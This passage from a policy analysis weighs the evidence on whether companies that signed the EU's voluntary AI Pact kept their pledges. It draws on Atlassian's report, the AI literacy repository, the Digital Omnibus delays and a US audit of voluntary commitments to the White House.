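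Companies also said that they wanted standards and guidance to arrive in time, and that they struggled to understand how the AI Act fits with other laws. Lam (2026), in *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*, heard similar worries about deadlines and guidance at the event, and reported that many companies had given the work to teams that already handled cybersecurity or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lam works for Jus Mundi, a legal technology company that signed the Pact, so this account comes from a participant too.

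### What 105 reports can show

At most 46% of the more than 230 signatories had reported. The rest did not necessarily break their pledge, because each report is due twelve months after a company joins. It would be fairer to compare the number of reports received with the number due by December 2025, but the Commission did not give that figure. If only the roughly 115 launch companies were due to report by then, about nine in ten did, a good result for a scheme without penalties. The share would be lower if many other companies joined in the last months of 2024.

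The Commission's claim, however, was about all signatories. More than half of them had not reported, and new ones were joining every week. The Commission did not explain how it knew what these companies had done. It may have heard from them at workshops or when they signed, but the 105 reports can't support a claim about companies that had not reported.

The claim is also modest, because a company can initiate a process by asking a lawyer to draft a governance strategy, before its management has approved one. The Commission did not say how many companies had adopted a strategy, finished their mapping or trained most of their staff. Under the wording of the pledges, a start might be enough, because signatories promised only their best efforts. So the Commission could be right that everyone was keeping the core commitments even if few companies had adopted a strategy.

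The claim that more than half of signatories did extra work is harder to interpret. The examples in the December announcement, such as human oversight, are all subjects of the optional commitments. The European Commission (2024) had already said at the launch that more than half of the first signatories had signed some of those, and its page on the Pact still says that over half have "pledged" them. The 2025 figure may therefore count signatories that promised extra work rather than those that did it.

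The European Commission describes the same majority differently on its achievements page, where it says the companies went further by adding to a collection of training practices, offering free training, helping smaller firms or adapting their GDPR processes to the AI Act. But adapting a GDPR process is a way of meeting a commitment and hardly counts as exceeding it.

In its announcement, the Commission linked to a short overview of the achievements, not to the reports themselves, and did not mention any checks on what companies had written. By July 2026, the list of signatories on the Pact page had grown to about 250. Many more reports should have come due by then, but the page gave no count.

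### Atlassian's report

Atlassian, the software company behind Jira and Trello, published its own report, *From Pledges to Practice* (2025), which is far more informative than the Commission's summary. It lists the three core commitments and two optional ones.

| Pledge | What Atlassian reported | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance strategy | Principles from 2023 and more than 175 internal reviews of AI products and uses | The principles and the blank review form, but not the completed reviews |
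| Mapping of high-risk systems | Reviews that look for high-risk uses, and rules that forbid customers such uses | The rules for customers; the report has no list or count of high-risk systems |
| AI literacy | An "AI School" with three levels, which about 90% of participants said advanced their understanding | Very little, as the report gives no number of participants |
| Information for business customers | Documents on how its AI features work and what their limits are | The documents |
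| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Icons, a coloured border and the notice "Uses AI. Verify results." | The product itself |

The reviews are the core of the system. A team that wants to build, buy or use an AI tool fills in a form about the tool's possible benefits, risks and trade-offs, then goes through it with a working group from legal, engineering and other departments. Staff need a completed review before they can use Atlassian's gateway to foundation models, the large models that other AI products run on. The company first asked as many teams as possible to complete reviews, whatever the level of risk, and later concentrated on the most important uses.

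Atlassian says its products and internal uses typically don't raise high-risk concerns. If a project looks as though it could be high-risk, the company works with the team to change it so that it no longer is. This may protect people better than a finished map of its high-risk systems would. But it also means the company is avoiding the Act's strictest duties, so its report can't show how a signatory prepares to meet them.

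The report is more believable than the statements companies made at the launch because it describes some things that went wrong. When a filter blocked a forbidden request, some customers kept rewording it or asked the support team why it had failed, because they did not realise it was forbidden. Other customers could not find the guidance Atlassian had written for them. The company also replaced the notice "Powered by AI. Content quality may vary." because it was vague and passive.

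On this evidence, Atlassian probably kept its pledges, and almost certainly the two optional ones, which anyone can check. It is less clear whether the Pact changed its behaviour. The reviews are based on principles published in 2023, the year before Atlassian signed, and the report does not date most of the later work. In a blog post about the report, Atlassian wrote that taking part had prompted it to look closely at programmes already under way. The Pact plausibly had a small effect, by giving the company a deadline to review its programmes and the public a document it would not otherwise have had.

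Atlassian was also an easy case. Workday and Bullhorn, which sell recruitment software, also signed the Pact, and a published map of their high-risk systems would reveal much more. Comparable reports from other signatories are hard to find. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of the company's work under the AI Act, covers two codes of practice, model testing and watermarks but does not mention the Pact. OpenAI may still have reported to the AI Office privately.

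### Training that began before the Pact

The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), a collection of training practices, began with 15 entries from a survey sent only to signatories. Companies described their training as fully in place in six entries, partly introduced in eight and still planned in one. The first version is dated 31 January 2025, two days before AI literacy became a legal duty.

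The Italian insurer Generali has one of the most detailed entries. It offers basic courses to all employees, intermediate ones to people who work with AI systems and advanced ones to those who build or maintain them. Staff must pass an assessment before taking the higher levels, and the courses use examples from insurance. Generali also runs internal academies for jobs such as data scientist and actuary. It reported that about 40% of participants saw their role change after the training.

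Generali's programme looks serious, but the company launched it in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The advertising company Criteo started its machine-learning course in 2016 and had trained a little over 130 people by the time of the survey, all from technical teams. Neither company can have started its training because of the Pact.

Booking.com's entry is more closely linked to the law. The travel company made a three-part course for its legal and public affairs staff on basic terms, its own AI systems and the regulations. One lesson used the models that detect credit card fraud, because the lawyers already dealt with fraud. Booking.com described the course as a test before the AI Act came into force, and measured how many people watched it or listened to the podcast version. But it credited the Act, not the Pact. Audience figures also do not show what people learned.

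Companies wrote these entries themselves. The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) warns that publication does not imply "endorsement or evaluation", and that copying a practice does not automatically create a presumption of compliance. The entries are good evidence that some signatories trained their staff, but they do not show what a typical signatory did, because the AI Office chose these entries as examples.

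The collection has since expanded beyond the Pact. According to the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, it now has more than 40 examples and includes the public sector. This kind of work also now has a legal basis, because the new version of Article 4, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces in *AI literacy*, requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The collection may be the most useful result of the pledges for a small firm that has to train its staff and doesn't know where to begin.

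### Feedback and the Digital Omnibus

Signatories also gave the European Commission feedback on complying with the Act and on the "financial burden" of doing so. The Commission says this feedback is informing its work on simplification, which includes the Digital Omnibus.

The Commission tabled its proposal on 19 November 2025 (A&O Shearman, *AI Omnibus approaches the finish line*, 2026), almost four weeks before it announced the 105 anniversary reports. Any feedback that shaped the proposal must therefore have arrived earlier, either in reports that companies sent in early or through webinars and workshops.

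The final law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives reasons that overlap with the signatories' complaints. Legislators wrote that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They justified the softer literacy duty partly with "experience shared by stakeholders". Neither passage mentions the Pact, and the stakeholders may not have been signatories.

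On a favourable reading, the Pact did what a trial period should. The Commission asked companies to try out the law early, the companies found that the standards they needed were not ready, and legislators changed the dates. The lack of standards was a real problem, because a provider that wants to show that its recruitment software is accurate enough needs an agreed way of measuring accuracy.

Someone who distrusts industry would see the Pact as a way to weaken the law. Companies received public credit for promising to comply early and told the Commission that compliance was expensive. The Commission then proposed later dates and fewer duties. AI literacy is the most awkward example for the Commission. In November it proposed ending companies' direct duty to train staff, and in December it praised signatories for their strong progress on AI literacy.

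The two positions can both be right, since an insurer with its own academies may easily meet a duty that a firm of ten people finds hard. But if so, the progress of large signatories did not show whether the duty suited small firms, and the evidence for softening it must have come from elsewhere.

The favourable reading seems stronger on the high-risk dates. The difficulties the Commission listed were mainly late standards, unclear guidance and overlapping laws, and companies can want these fixed without wanting weaker duties. However, the list is the Commission's own account, and the Commission did not say what signatories had asked for on costs. The signatories' submissions would show whether they wanted help with compliance or fewer obligations.

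### Early preparation for a later deadline

Parliament and the Council reached a deal with the Commission on 6 May 2026. The resulting law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". The law delays the rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for regulated products. In its text, the European Union justifies the delay partly by the cost of keeping the old dates.

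The delay also lengthened the pledges, because the EU AI Office (2024) had set each one to end when the matching rules began to apply. A company that sells recruitment software and signed at the launch originally promised about 22 months of best efforts on its high-risk systems, but its pledge now lasts 38 months. Signatories agreed to report only once, after twelve months. If this company reported in December 2025, it does not have to report again in the two years before the rules begin.

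A company that mapped its AI systems in 2025 is further ahead of the law than planned, though parts of that mapping may already be out of date. Legislators have since narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience. They also moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's separate machinery law. A manufacturer that signed the Pact may therefore have to reclassify some of its systems, but its list of where it uses AI remains useful.

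In hindsight, companies that waited lost little and gained at least sixteen months to prepare. But they took a risk, because the old deadline remained law until a week before it would have applied. Early work protected signatories against that risk, which is the best argument for what they did in 2025. The argument is weaker for companies that sign now, because the hiring rules are a year away and the product rules are further off. The European Commission still promotes the Pact, and companies can join until the Act fully applies.

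### A scorecard from the United States

Researchers have audited a comparable set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on AI that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, watermarking and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it one point for each indicator that the evidence satisfied.

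The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that someone could steal to run a trained model elsewhere. The average score for this was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done the work without disclosing it, which is quite likely for security work. Wang and colleagues also point out that some commitments were a poor fit for some companies, since a few signatories hardly develop models at all.

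These scores are a poor guide to whether signatories kept the AI Pact's pledges, even though nine of the sixteen companies also signed the Pact, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Palantir. The White House commitments were about powerful generative models, which the AI Office left out of the pledges, and the Pact contains nothing about model weights. Most of the Pact's signatories are also very different from these companies, and many are small. The evidence stops about three months after the Pact's launch, too early for the Pact to have had much effect. The scores also don't match who joined the Pact. Of the two best-known companies that stayed out, Meta was among the six highest scorers and Apple came last.

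The method would be easier to apply to the Pact than the scores. An auditor would first need to know which optional commitments each company had signed, then turn phrases such as "promote AI literacy" into questions with definite answers, such as what share of the staff who use AI have had training, how many systems the company has checked, and how many of those it found to be high-risk. Even Atlassian would lose points on such questions, because its report describes a process for finding high-risk systems but not the results.

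The auditor would also need to know what each company was already doing in September 2024, and to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. Otherwise Generali would get full credit for a programme from 2019. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly within about six months of making a commitment and say whether it changed what they did. The AI Office could still ask signatories whether their pledges changed what they did, and it could publish the reports it already has if the companies agree.

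Researchers could have checked the transparency pledges without the companies' help. During 2025, they could have tested chatbots and image generators from signatories and other companies, and counted how many identified themselves as AI or marked their output. Researchers would learn much less about the Pact from the same test now, because the law has since made both measures compulsory, whether or not a company signed.
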